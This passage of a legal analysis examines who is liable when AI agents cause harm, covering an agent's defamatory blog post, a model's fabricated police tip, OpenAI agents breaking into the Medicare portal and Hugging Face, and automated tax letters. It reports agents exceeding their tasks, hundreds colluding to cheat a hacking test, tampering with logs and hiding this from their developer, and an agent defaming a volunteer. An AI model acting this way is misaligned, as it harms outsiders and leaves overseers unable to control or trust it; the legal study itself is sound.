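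The department received the tip on 18 July, but it went to spam and did not reach the homicide detectives. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October by their account, or 8 October by Anthropic's. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

The tip named nobody, so it is hard to find a victim with a claim. It would be easier if the model had named a neighbour and detectives had questioned him. Pennsylvania makes it a crime to pretend to give the police information about an offence when you know you have none. A person who had typed the same words would probably be guilty, but no one at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports law professor Gabriel Weil's warning that an agent might do something a person could be prosecuted for, while present law holds nobody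 responsible. That fits the criminal law here, but a neighbour named in the tip could still sue Anthropic for negligence.

### Which regimes apply

Suppose the attack on Shambaugh had happened in the EU and both the operator and the programmer lived there. The table adds defamation law, which is outside the five regimes.

| Regime | Bound party? | Triggering act? | Recognised harm? | Enforceable? |
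|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Probably the operator | Yes, publishing personal data | Yes | Only once someone identifies the operator |
| Consumer | No, the operator is not a trader | – | – | – |
| Administrative | No, the operator is a private person | – | – | – |
| Anti-discrimination | No, he sought no job, home or service from the operator | – | – | – |
| Human rights | Only the state | Possibly, a failure to protect him | Yes, damage to reputation | Yes, but only against the state |
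| Defamation | Yes, whoever published the post | Yes, if it contains damaging false facts | Yes | Only once someone identifies the publisher |

Consumer law requires both a trader and a consumer. The operator was running a hobby experiment, and the programmer bought nothing. Anthropic is a trader, but the police were not its customers when the tip arrived. If a restaurant owner used an agent to post fake reviews of a rival, EU consumer law would ban the reviews, mainly to protect the diners who read them. Australia's broader ban on misleading conduct wouldn't help the programmer either, because it covers only conduct in trade or commerce.

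Administrative law would apply only if the police acted on the tip, for example by searching the neighbour's house. It would let him challenge the police's actions, but not those of Anthropic's model.

The European Convention on Human Rights protects reputation as part of private life, but a person can sue another private person only under national law. If national law provides no claim, the state may be at fault. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), an unknown person placed a sexual advertisement on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old boy. The internet provider refused to reveal whose connection it was, and Finnish courts had no power to make it do so. The European Court of Human Rights held that Finland had failed to protect the boy. An adult programmer insulted on a blog would have a weaker claim, because the Court stressed that the advertisement had exposed a child to sexual approaches.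 But the ruling means that a state can't leave victims of serious harm without any way to find the culprit.

### When an agent's work is a household activity

The GDPR doesn't apply when a person processes data "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Without this exemption, anyone with an address book would be a controller. Rathbun's operator might argue that running an agent at home for fun is a purely personal activity. Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, both on an older law with the same wording, suggest that this argument would fail.

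In *Lindqvist* (C-101/01, 2003), a Swedish church volunteer had made web pages at home about her parish colleagues. She described their jobs and hobbies, mostly in a friendly tone, and mentioned that one had hurt her foot and was working half-time. The Court held that the exemption covers only private or family life. It does not cover publishing data on the internet, where an indefinite number of people can read it, even if the publisher has no commercial motive.

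In *Ryneš* (C-212/13, 2014), a Czech man put up a camera after repeated attacks on his house. It filmed the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite as well as his own, and the recordings helped identify two suspects. The Court held that even though he only wanted to protect his family, the filming wasn't a purely personal activity because the camera pointed outwards from his private setting. The camera could still be lawful if he had a legal basis for it, and the Court noted that protecting one's home and family could count as one.

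The same ruling gave correspondence and address books as examples of personal activity, even when they concern other people's private lives. These examples help with the many things an agent does out of public view.

| What an agent does for a private person | Does the exemption apply? |
|---|---|
| Emails a friend about a neighbour's illness | Probably |
| Looks up a new acquaintance and keeps notes for its user | Probably |
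| Writes to someone's employer accusing them of fraud | Doubtful |
| Posts the accusation on a public blog | Almost certainly not |

The email to the employer is private correspondence in form, but its purpose is to damage the person's working life. Under the narrow reading of the household exemption in *Ryneš*, a court could well decide that the email reaches too far outside the household to qualify.

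Research is harder to classify. Rathbun looked into Shambaugh before writing about him. If a person did this in order to publish an attack, a court could treat the search and the post as one activity, and the GDPR would cover both. But according to the operator, no human had any purpose in mind when Rathbun did the search. The exemption also doesn't limit how many people's data can be collected. Legislators could assume that a private person had time to look into only a few people, but an agent can compile notes on a thousand strangers overnight and never publish any of them. Those strangers would probably never find out, and their data could still leak.

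An operator who falls outside the exemption may still have a defence. EU countries must reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, and they can exempt journalism from much of the GDPR. In 2019 the Court of Justice held that a Latvian man who filmed police officers and put the video on YouTube might qualify for the journalism exemption, although he was not a professional journalist. A blogger could make the same argument for a post criticising how a software project treats contributors, but the argument is weaker if the post contains invented facts about a volunteer's private motives.

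### Who is the controller of a personal agent

If the GDPR applies, someone has to answer for Shambaugh's data as controller, meaning whoever decided why and how to process it. It makes sense to treat the operator as controller, because they set the agent up to publish about its dealings with people by giving it a public blog and telling it to respond by itself. A defence lawyer would say the operator didn't decide why or how to process the data, since they didn't know about the post. But if courts accepted that, a person would have fewer duties the less they supervised their agent.

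OpenClaw's developers are unlikely to be controllers. They wrote a program that other people run on their own machines, and the GDPR's preamble only encourages software makers to take data protection into account. The companies whose models the agent used handled some of the data. They are controllers when they handle it for their own purposes, such as keeping conversations to train models. When they only return text at a customer's request, they would usually describe themselves as processors, who handle data on someone else's instructions.

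A company that runs the whole agent for subscribers is closer to a controller, because it typically decides which tools the agent has, what it remembers and how long the records last. The Court of Justice has also interpreted joint control broadly. In 2018 it held that a German education company shared control with Facebook over data about visitors to the company's Facebook page, although the company never saw the data itself. Joint controllers don't need to have equal responsibility.

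Whether the provider is a controller or a processor matters most when the household exemption covers the user. According to the GDPR's preamble, the exemption doesn't extend to companies that provide the means for household processing. But if such a company is only a processor, its own duties are mainly about security and record-keeping, and the duty to keep data accurate falls on a controller. Suppose a subscriber's agent privately tells 30 members of a sports club that their treasurer has stolen money, and a court treats the messages as personal correspondence. The subscriber is exempt and the provider says it only followed instructions, so the treasurer has nobody from whom she can demand a correction. If the provider counts as a controller, she can demand one from the provider.

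The Court's December 2025 judgment in *Russmedia* (C-492/23) strengthens her case. An unknown person had placed an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The Court held that the marketplace was itself a controller of the data in the advertisement, partly because it published advertisements for its own commercial purposes. The marketplace must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publication and check that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent. An agent provider has more influence over the text than a marketplace does, because its system writes it. But the provider doesn't publish a subscriber's private messages to attract readers,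 so the comparison with a marketplace is stronger when the agent posts publicly.

Once the victim has identified a data controller, she can demand, without proving carelessness, that it correct or delete inaccurate data. She may also be able to claim compensation. The right to correction works better for a factual claim such as "she stole €4,000" than for an opinion such as "he is prejudiced", because the opinion has no accurate version to replace it.

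A victim in the EU can have a page removed from the search results for her name even if its author remains unknown. In 2022 the Court of Justice held, in case C-460/20, that a search engine must do this if she shows that a significant part of the page's information is manifestly inaccurate. She doesn't need a judgment against the author first. The page stays online, though, and another agent may find it another way and repeat it.

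### What defamation law adds

Defamation law fits the harm better than any of the five regimes. It protects reputation, applies between private persons, and doesn't require the victim to have had a previous relationship with the publisher. It would cover the accusation against the treasurer even though only 30 people received it.

But Shambaugh might not win such a case. Courts generally require a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. Calling someone prejudiced because he refused a piece of code is probably an opinion, since readers can look at the refusal and judge for themselves. Some of the details the agent invented may not be damaging. He calls the post defamatory, which is fair in ordinary speech, but his lawyer would have to identify specific statements that meet the legal standard.

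In the United States, a private person usually also has to show at least negligence. In May 2025, a Georgia court rejected a claim by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described to a journalist as accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon established that the story was wrong, OpenAI had warned its users about errors, and Walters hadn't shown that the company was negligent. Rathbun's post had no such warning, and many readers believed it. The operator had told the agent not to ask before replying to people, which is fairly good evidence of carelessness, and the attack stayed online after the agent posted an apology.

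The developer of the underlying model would be harder to hold liable, because Shambaugh would have to find out which of several models wrote the post and show that its developer should have prevented it. A federal statute largely protects GitHub from liability for what its users publish.

Australian law is stricter on publishers. In *Voller* (2021), the High Court held that newspapers had published the comments other people left on their Facebook pages, whether or not they knew what the comments said, because they had set up the pages and encouraged comments. Parliaments have since given online intermediaries more defences, but someone who creates a blog and tells an agent to fill it would struggle to argue that they took no part in publishing it. Since June 2025, people in Australia have also been able to sue others, including private individuals, for serious invasions of privacy. They must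 prove intent or recklessness, so an operator who was merely inattentive would not be liable under that law.

Defamation law might hinder the neighbour named in a police tip. Many legal systems shield people who report suspicions to the police, in some places completely and in others unless they act maliciously, so that witnesses aren't afraid to come forward. There is little reason to extend this protection to the developer of a model that makes up a sighting as example content, since the model is not a witness, but courts haven't settled this.

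### Finding the person behind the agent

Shambaugh wrote that there was "zero traceability" to whoever ran the agent. That was true for an ordinary reader but legally overstated. Victims can ask a court to order a website to reveal the information it holds about an account, though US courts usually grant such an order against an anonymous speaker only if the claim looks sound. GitHub's terms allow automated accounts only if a human takes responsibility for them, and the model companies probably had payment details. Shambaugh also found clues to the operator's location, which he kept private to avoid a witch hunt. But pursuing any of these leads costs money, and an operator who used a throwaway email address and ran a freely available model on their own computer could leave very little to find.

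Telling people that they are dealing with an AI wouldn't have helped, because Rathbun had already identified itself as an agent. Shambaugh didn't have the operator's name. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) argue that developers should borrow a principle from the law on human agents, under which other people need to know who the principal is. They want a model's honesty to include disclosing its principal. Their subject is online commerce, where a seller can refuse to deal with an agent that won't name its principal, but the target of a blog post can't refuse to be written about.

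*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) goes further by proposing a registry that ties every agent to an identified person or company. The paper points out that the technical standards agents use to communicate can confirm that an agent exists and has permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. Under the proposal, software would check an agent's legal authority as it acts and could withdraw that authority, and organisations would admit only registered agents. The design still needs testing, and the paper lists participants who stay outside it as one of its limits. Rathbun's operator, who chose a setup in which no single company saw everything the agent did, might well have been one of them. Registration would not have helped with the police tip either, since Anthropic's identity was never in doubt once the company had found the problem.

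Another approach is to make the developer pay, so the victim doesn't need to find the user. Stanciuc reports that a draft bill by US Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The victim wouldn't have to prove negligence, but would still have to know whose model it was. The White House has also told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, but this instruction doesn't cover hobbyists.

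Identifying the person behind an agent can harm people who have done nothing wrong. Someone might use an agent to publish evidence against an employer or to ask about leaving a violent partner. The Philadelphia tip form let the model submit a false sighting without giving a name, but frightened witnesses need that anonymity too. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that Austria had violated freedom of expression because its courts ordered a newspaper to reveal who had written hostile comments about politicians without weighing the value of anonymity.

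One compromise is to let agents operate under pseudonyms while the platform or an independent body keeps the operator's real name and releases it only if a court orders it to. It would make sense to require this only of agents that publish material or message strangers without anyone approving the content.

Even this limited rule would be hard to enforce, because a website can't reliably tell an agent from a person. An operator can avoid registration by claiming to have written the posts personally. To prevent that, the site would have to verify every user. South Korea tried something similar in 2007, when it made large websites check the identity of people who posted comments. In 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of two popular Korean services. The country's Constitutional Court struck down the rule the following year, finding no clear evidence that it had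 reduced illegal posts.

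## A developer's agent breaks into other people's systems

Shambaugh never learned who was running the agent that attacked him. OpenAI, by contrast, has admitted that agents it developed and ran entered other organisations' computers without permission in June and July 2026. The victims were an Australian government agency and Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. Although we know who was responsible, it is still unclear which law OpenAI broke, if any.

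### The Medicare portal and Hugging Face

Services Australia is the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into non-public parts of the agency's statistics portal. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. OpenAI was using it internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

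| Date | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By now, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal | 88 |
| Nine days after the email | The prime minister's office hears of it | 92 |

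OpenAI discovered the incident while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It then waited at least four weeks before emailing the agency, at 2.42am, at an address for tip-offs from the public. The government was also slow, taking nine days, but OpenAI caused most of the delay. It has since apologised.

The Hugging Face break-in was much larger. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports the figures that Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave a US Senate subcommittee in September. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a test of their hacking skills, intending to keep them in an isolated environment. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in. Painter called the break-in an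 offshoot of a more ambitious effort to cheat on the test, which the agents then spent days trying to conceal. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, well before it told Australia about the earlier one.

### Five regimes and a break-in

The table puts the four questions to the Medicare incident and adds criminal hacking law, which is outside the five regimes.

| Regime | Bound party? | Triggering act? | Recognised harm? | Enforceable? |
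|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Services Australia, and probably OpenAI | Only if the agent reached personal information | Apparently none | – |
| Consumer | Yes, OpenAI is a business | Not the break-in itself; possibly its claims about safety | Doubtful | Yes, if it misled people |
| Administrative | Yes, Services Australia | No decision about a citizen | – | – |
| Anti-discrimination | Possibly | No link to a protected characteristic | – | – |
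| Human rights | No national bill of rights | – | – | – |
| Hacking law | Yes, any person or company | Yes, unauthorised access | Yes | Only with proof of intent |

Some of these regimes would apply if the facts were slightly different. If the agent had altered a record and Services Australia had stopped someone's payments as a result, that person could challenge the agency's decision. If the agent had copied patients' files in a European country, the patients might have a human rights claim against the state. In *I v. Finland* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights held Finland responsible because a public hospital had not protected a nurse's medical records from her colleagues. But neither regime would apply to OpenAI.

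Hugging Face is in a similar position. It wasn't OpenAI's customer, and privacy law protects its users rather than the company. Its own losses might include staff time, investigators' fees and perhaps lost business. California courts generally don't award negligence damages for purely financial loss when nobody is hurt and no property is damaged, so what seems the natural remedy may be unavailable. Hugging Face could also sue for interference with its belongings, an old claim that the state's Supreme Court applied to computers in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). It would have to show that someone interfered intentionally and harmed the computer system or its usefulness. Hugging Face might win on one of these grounds, but it would not be an easy case.

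### Who has to report a break-in

Under Australia's Privacy Act, an organisation must notify the privacy regulator and the people affected if personal information it holds is accessed or disclosed without authorisation, or lost, and serious harm to at least one person is likely. It doesn't have to notify them if it has managed to prevent that harm. If it only suspects such a breach, it must take reasonable steps to find out within 30 days.

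OpenAI told Services Australia that its review had "found no evidence" that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. The agent had read some program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. If it did nothing more, the duty to notify did not apply. However, the review did not prove that no such access occurred, and OpenAI was describing its own agent. The agency could check the claim against its own records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later said there was a "clear indication" that nobody's personal details had been taken, but his government has not published the findings of its review. Services Australia probably had to consider whether a notifiable breach had occurred, since an intruder had been inside a health agency's server, but it didn't have to write to patients if it concluded that there had been no such breach.

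The larger problem is that this duty binds the organisation that holds the data. The agency's 30 days could not start until it suspected a breach, which it did only after reading OpenAI's email. Even if the agent had copied a million patient files, the Privacy Act's notification rules would probably have required Services Australia, not OpenAI, to notify the patients. OpenAI would have broken a different rule, against collecting personal information by unlawful or unfair means. The drafters had no reason to require intruders to report break-ins, because human intruders don't report themselves, but a company can reasonably be expected to report a break-in when it discovers that its own agent was responsible.

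The EU's GDPR has the same structure. A controller must report a personal data breach to its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it.

AI laws could fill this gap, since they bind developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report any of four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

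| Critical safety incident under California's law | Medicare | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, causing death or injury | No | No |
| A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm | No | No |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | No | No |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | No sign of it | Arguable |

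A "catastrophic risk" is a risk that one incident will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. An autonomous cyberattack counts only if it could cause harm on that scale. So an agent could break into hundreds of small companies, cost each of them $1 million and stay below the threshold.

The fourth kind of incident requires no injury, but it excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, and Painter testified that they had tried to interfere with logs and disguise what they had done. A regulator could argue that hundreds of agents hacking a company together and hiding it from their developer shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could reply that hacking Hugging Face is far less dangerous than hacking a power grid. The public may not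 find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because the statute exempts such reports from the state's public records law.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, but since its 2026 amendment it largely follows California's high thresholds. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" more broadly, including serious harm to property and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, with no minimum number of victims. But lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that its developer uses only internally, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case.

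Under all three laws, the report goes to a regulator. None of them requires the developer to tell the organisation whose systems the agent broke into, even though that organisation has the most urgent need to repair them.

### The intent requirement

The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to "intentionally" access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Victims with losses of at least $5,000 can also sue under it, but they too must show the access was intentional.

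Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate subcommittee to take any of the long reports on what happened at OpenAI and replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". The result, he said, would read like an indictment that included the defendant's confession. Under US law, a company is generally responsible for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. But software isn't an employee, and no employee appears to have wanted the break-in.

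*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Justice Department policy that prosecutors must be ready to prove the defendant knew, "at the time of the defendant's conduct", the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the department, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the current statute.

Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer, disagrees. He argues that only the first company to have such an incident could say it didn't know its agents might do this. After the second, third or fourth incident, a repeat would be "at a minimum knowing".

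His argument is weaker for these two incidents than for future ones, because OpenAI may not have known about the first, the Medicare break-in, until August, after the Hugging Face break-in. He also conflates knowing that some break-in will happen with knowing about a particular one. Suppose one run in 100 million ends in a break-in (an invented figure). A developer that carries out a billion runs should expect about ten break-ins, and the chance of none is about 1 in 22,000. The developer is then practically certain that some agent will break in somewhere, but it doesn't know which agent, when or where. Criminal courts usually require more specific knowledge. A construction company that builds enough tunnels can also be nearly certain that a worker will die, but prosecutors wouldn't charge it with knowingly killing him, though they might charge it with carelessness if it had skimped on safety.

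Australian law has the same difficulty. A person commits the federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data only if they intended to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites a Guardian report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare incident.

Without the intent requirement, an employee who opened the wrong folder by mistake could be a criminal, and so could a researcher whose program followed a link it shouldn't have. Prosecutors have used the US statute aggressively even with the requirement. Dropping the requirement for everyone in order to reach AI developers would be a mistake.

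At the hearing, Ohm proposed a narrower change: strict liability, which doesn't require the victim to prove intent or carelessness, when an agent causes death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. He accepts that negligence, product liability and consumer protection law may already cover some of these incidents, but he expects "a lot of confusing case law" and would prefer a clear statute. His proposal wouldn't have covered either of OpenAI's incidents, unless a court counted a statistics portal or a website for sharing models as critical infrastructure. Gabriel Weil warns more broadly that present law may hold nobody responsible for what an agent does. His warning is convincing for the crime of hacking, but it goes too far if it includes civil claims, which often don't require intent.

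### The case for existing law

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), thinks existing law should be tried first. At a Reuters event on 25 September, he criticised language that treats agents like people, because companies can use it to avoid blame for outcomes they caused. He said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks what to do about the tool. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) calls these remarks the clearest statement yet from a Trump administration official on liability for autonomous agents.

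The comparison with a tool is harder to accept here because OpenAI hadn't asked its agents to break into Hugging Face. Ferguson's stronger argument is the statute, since its ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices doesn't require intent. A company can deceive people with a safety promise that turns out to be false, even if it believed the promise.

In 2024, when Ferguson was an ordinary commissioner, he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that a practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that people can't avoid, and that the FTC should not punish a developer for what its users might do. Under his leadership, the FTC cancelled the Rytr order in late 2025. His dissent doesn't conflict with his view of OpenAI, because OpenAI was running the agents itself. But his test requires injured consumers, and so far the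 known victims are a company and a foreign government agency.

The FTC has nevertheless opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, which it confirmed on 30 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal document demands of more than 50 pages each. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) says the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, and that the FTC plans to make executives testify. The request for marketing materials suggests a deception case, in which investigators would compare what the companies told the public with what they knew. Such a case would avoid some of the difficulty about injury. The FTC could also treat it as deception if a company broke the safety commitments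 that leading developers made at the White House in September.

Even a successful case might do little for the victims. For a first violation of its general ban, the FTC can usually get only an order to stop, with fines if the company later disobeys. Such an order could force OpenAI to improve its controls, but Hugging Face would probably not get its costs back.

### Two lawsuits in California

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco state court on 29 September. It wants an injunction barring the company and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission, and doesn't ask for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" but accepts that the incident was serious.

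Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains LASST's legal theory. California's computer crime statute covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. OpenAI could respond that its agents acted on their own. LASST therefore relies on a second statute, in force since January 2026, which bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

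The second statute removes a defence, but LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, and the company may still present evidence about causation and about what it could have foreseen. To prove knowledge, LASST alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. If internal messages show that staff watched the agents misbehave and let them continue, the company's knowledge would be much more specific than the statistical kind.

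LASST also has to explain why it has the right to sue. The computer crime statute gives that right to the owner or lessee of the affected computer or data, and the second statute refers to harm "to the plaintiff". Hugging Face would fit both descriptions better than LASST.

California doesn't have that problem. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court on 16 November. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, describes two main arguments in the suit. The first is that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, because it was developing models that ignored instructions, hid their misbehaviour and attacked other companies. The second is that OpenAI is a "public nuisance", meaning something that interferes with the health, safety or property of a whole community. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its business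 practices and give up profits from the risky ones. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. It also points to the technical and independent reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. The first argument is a poor defence to a claim of deception, because a company can't excuse a false promise by showing that its competitors had the same problem.

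Public nuisance law helps the state because Bonta doesn't have to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended to hack a computer. Courts disagree about how broadly it applies. In 2017, a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law didn't cover the marketing and sale of a lawful product. OpenAI's conduct is in one respect closer to an ordinary nuisance, such as a factory leaking fumes, than the conduct in those cases, because OpenAI ran the agents itself. But fumes affect everyone in the neighbourhood, and the state will have to show how a break-in at one company affected the public.

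Both suits are at an early stage, and no trial has yet tested either theory against these facts. Neither suit would compensate Hugging Face or Services Australia.

### Reasonable limits or liability without fault

The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be liable for what they build. Two proposals in Congress would give such lawsuits a firmer basis. Stanciuc describes one from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make developers liable for the resulting harm if they don't set reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. The other, a draft from Representative Lori Trahan, would make even careful developers liable.

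| | Hawley–Murphy bill | Trahan draft |
|---|---|---|
| What the victim must show | No reasonable limits on hacking skills, and harm | Harm from the developer's AI |
| Who pays if the developer was careful | The victim | The developer |
| Would it cover the false police tip? | Probably not | Possibly, if someone suffered harm |

The first proposal requires a court to decide what limits are reasonable. A model that can find weaknesses in software is useful to the people who repair them, so removing the skill altogether would also do harm. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was measuring this skill and failed to keep the agents contained. The bill would cover that case only if "limits" includes containment. The Medicare agent is an easier example, because researching medical spending doesn't require breaking into anything. A victim would also need evidence of the developer's safeguards, and the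 developer holds that evidence, as Workday held its bias test results.

The Trahan draft avoids most of this argument and also affects how often developers take risks. Suppose a test is worth $300,000 to a developer but, even with every reasonable safeguard, has a 1% chance of causing a break-in that costs someone else $50 million. The expected loss is $500,000, which is more than the test is worth. If developers are liable only for carelessness, this one will run the test, because it has been careful and others will bear the loss. If it is liable regardless of care, it will cancel the test or find a safer way to run it.

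Strict liability might lead developers to run too few of these tests, because they would pay for all the harm while part of the benefit went to others. If a test helped protect hospitals from attack, for example, the developer would earn little from it. Strict liability also compensates victims only as far as the defendant can pay. OpenAI could pay Hugging Face's costs, but a small company whose agent disabled a payment network might go bankrupt. The Trahan approach still seems better for harm to outsiders like Hugging Face, who had no say in the test and could have protected themselves only with security that a leading AI lab could not defeat.

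Neither proposal would have helped Australia much, because Services Australia's losses seem small and it most needed a notification email in June, or at least in August. When the White House told AI companies on 9 October to report incidents, it warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". But the instruction has no statutory deadline, so it's unclear what would happen if a company again waited four weeks.

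### Australia's plan for 2027

Australia plans to introduce a bill in parliament in 2027. On 10 November, Albanese announced a new regulator that will be able to impose significant penalties, and safety standards for all frontier AI companies operating in the country. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and quickly notify the government of incidents. Bot Mutiny adds that the government is considering duties to manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks and keep up with new standards.

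On the same day, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned after the Medicare incident. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour (conduct that departs from what the developer or user intended). Another is to look at legal protection for companies that report promptly, modelled on an existing rule that limits how the government can use what a company tells it about a cyberattack. That might encourage companies to report, but it should not protect them from claims by the people they have harmed.

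The threshold for reporting will be hard to set. California's is so high that the Medicare break-in falls far below it. But if developers had to report every departure from instructions, a company with billions of runs could send the regulator so many trivial cases that its staff might miss an important one. A sensible rule could require developers to report any unauthorised entry into someone else's system to its owner within a day or two of discovering it, whatever the damage, and to report other misbehaviour to the regulator only when it is serious. The recommendation doesn't specify a deadline or who should receive the reports.

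As part of the review, officials are also to consider a new offence of "failure to prevent". A company could be guilty if an AI model it developed did harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Australia already has an offence of this kind for foreign bribery. Since September 2024, a company has been guilty if an employee or other associate bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone in management knew of the bribe.

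An offence modelled on the bribery law would deal with the intent problem without turning honest mistakes into crimes, because a company that took reasonable steps to prevent the harm would have a defence. Under the bribery law, the company has to prove that its steps were reasonable. The same rule would make sense for AI developers, who know far more about their own safeguards than Australian prosecutors do. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants to go further and make the people in charge of AI companies criminally liable, arguing that fines have little effect on such wealthy companies.

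It isn't certain that any of this would have applied to the Medicare break-in. Albanese called the incident "minor" in terms of privacy, and a court might find too little harm for a criminal offence. When a reporter asked Albanese whether it would have broken the planned laws, he didn't answer directly.

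## A public authority lets an agent decide

Administrative law played almost no part in the earlier cases, because companies or private individuals ran the agents. When a tax office or benefits agency runs one, administrative law also applies, which should give the person affected more protection. But many of its rules cover only decisions, and Australian judges have disagreed about whether an outcome counts as a decision if no official decided on it.

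### The letter to Joseph Pintarich

Joseph Pintarich, an Australian taxpayer, filed four years' tax returns late. In November 2014 the tax office told him that he owed A$1,156,787.72, of which about A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest, and an official in Hobart handled the request. After speaking to Pintarich, the official entered information into a computer template. The system produced a letter, which the official didn't read before it went out. In it, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, including estimated interest, by the end of January. That was about A$318,000 less than the debt. Pintarich gave the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time.

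In May 2016 the office waived only a small part of the interest. Pintarich argued that it had already used its power in 2014 to waive the interest and could not use it again. The Federal Court of Australia ruled against him by two judges to one in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018).

The majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, read the letter as Pintarich had. But they held that a decision generally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it in an act that makes it final. The official had concluded that Pintarich could have more time to pay. He had reached no conclusion about the interest, because he wrongly believed that a more senior officer had to approve waivers above A$75,000. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair and might make it harder for people to rely on official letters, but they thought such a situation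 was "unlikely to arise very often".

Justice Kerr dissented. The majority had taken their definition from a case about whether a tribunal member could still consider new arguments after signing his decision, and nobody in that case doubted that he had reached a conclusion. Kerr wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static", because software now does some or all of the work. He would have asked whether the official was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the outside world would see the result as a decision. Kerr argued that if the official had dictated a letter and signed a mistyped version without checking it, the office could not have disowned it, and he saw no difference between that situation and this one. He also doubted that such cases would remain rare.

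The High Court refused to hear an appeal because it had too little prospect of success, according to The Tax Institute (2018). The Federal Court had also decided it was too late in the case for Pintarich to argue that the letter was a contract or a promise the office had to keep. Someone else could raise those arguments from the start, but Australian courts rarely hold an authority to a promise about how it will use a statutory power.

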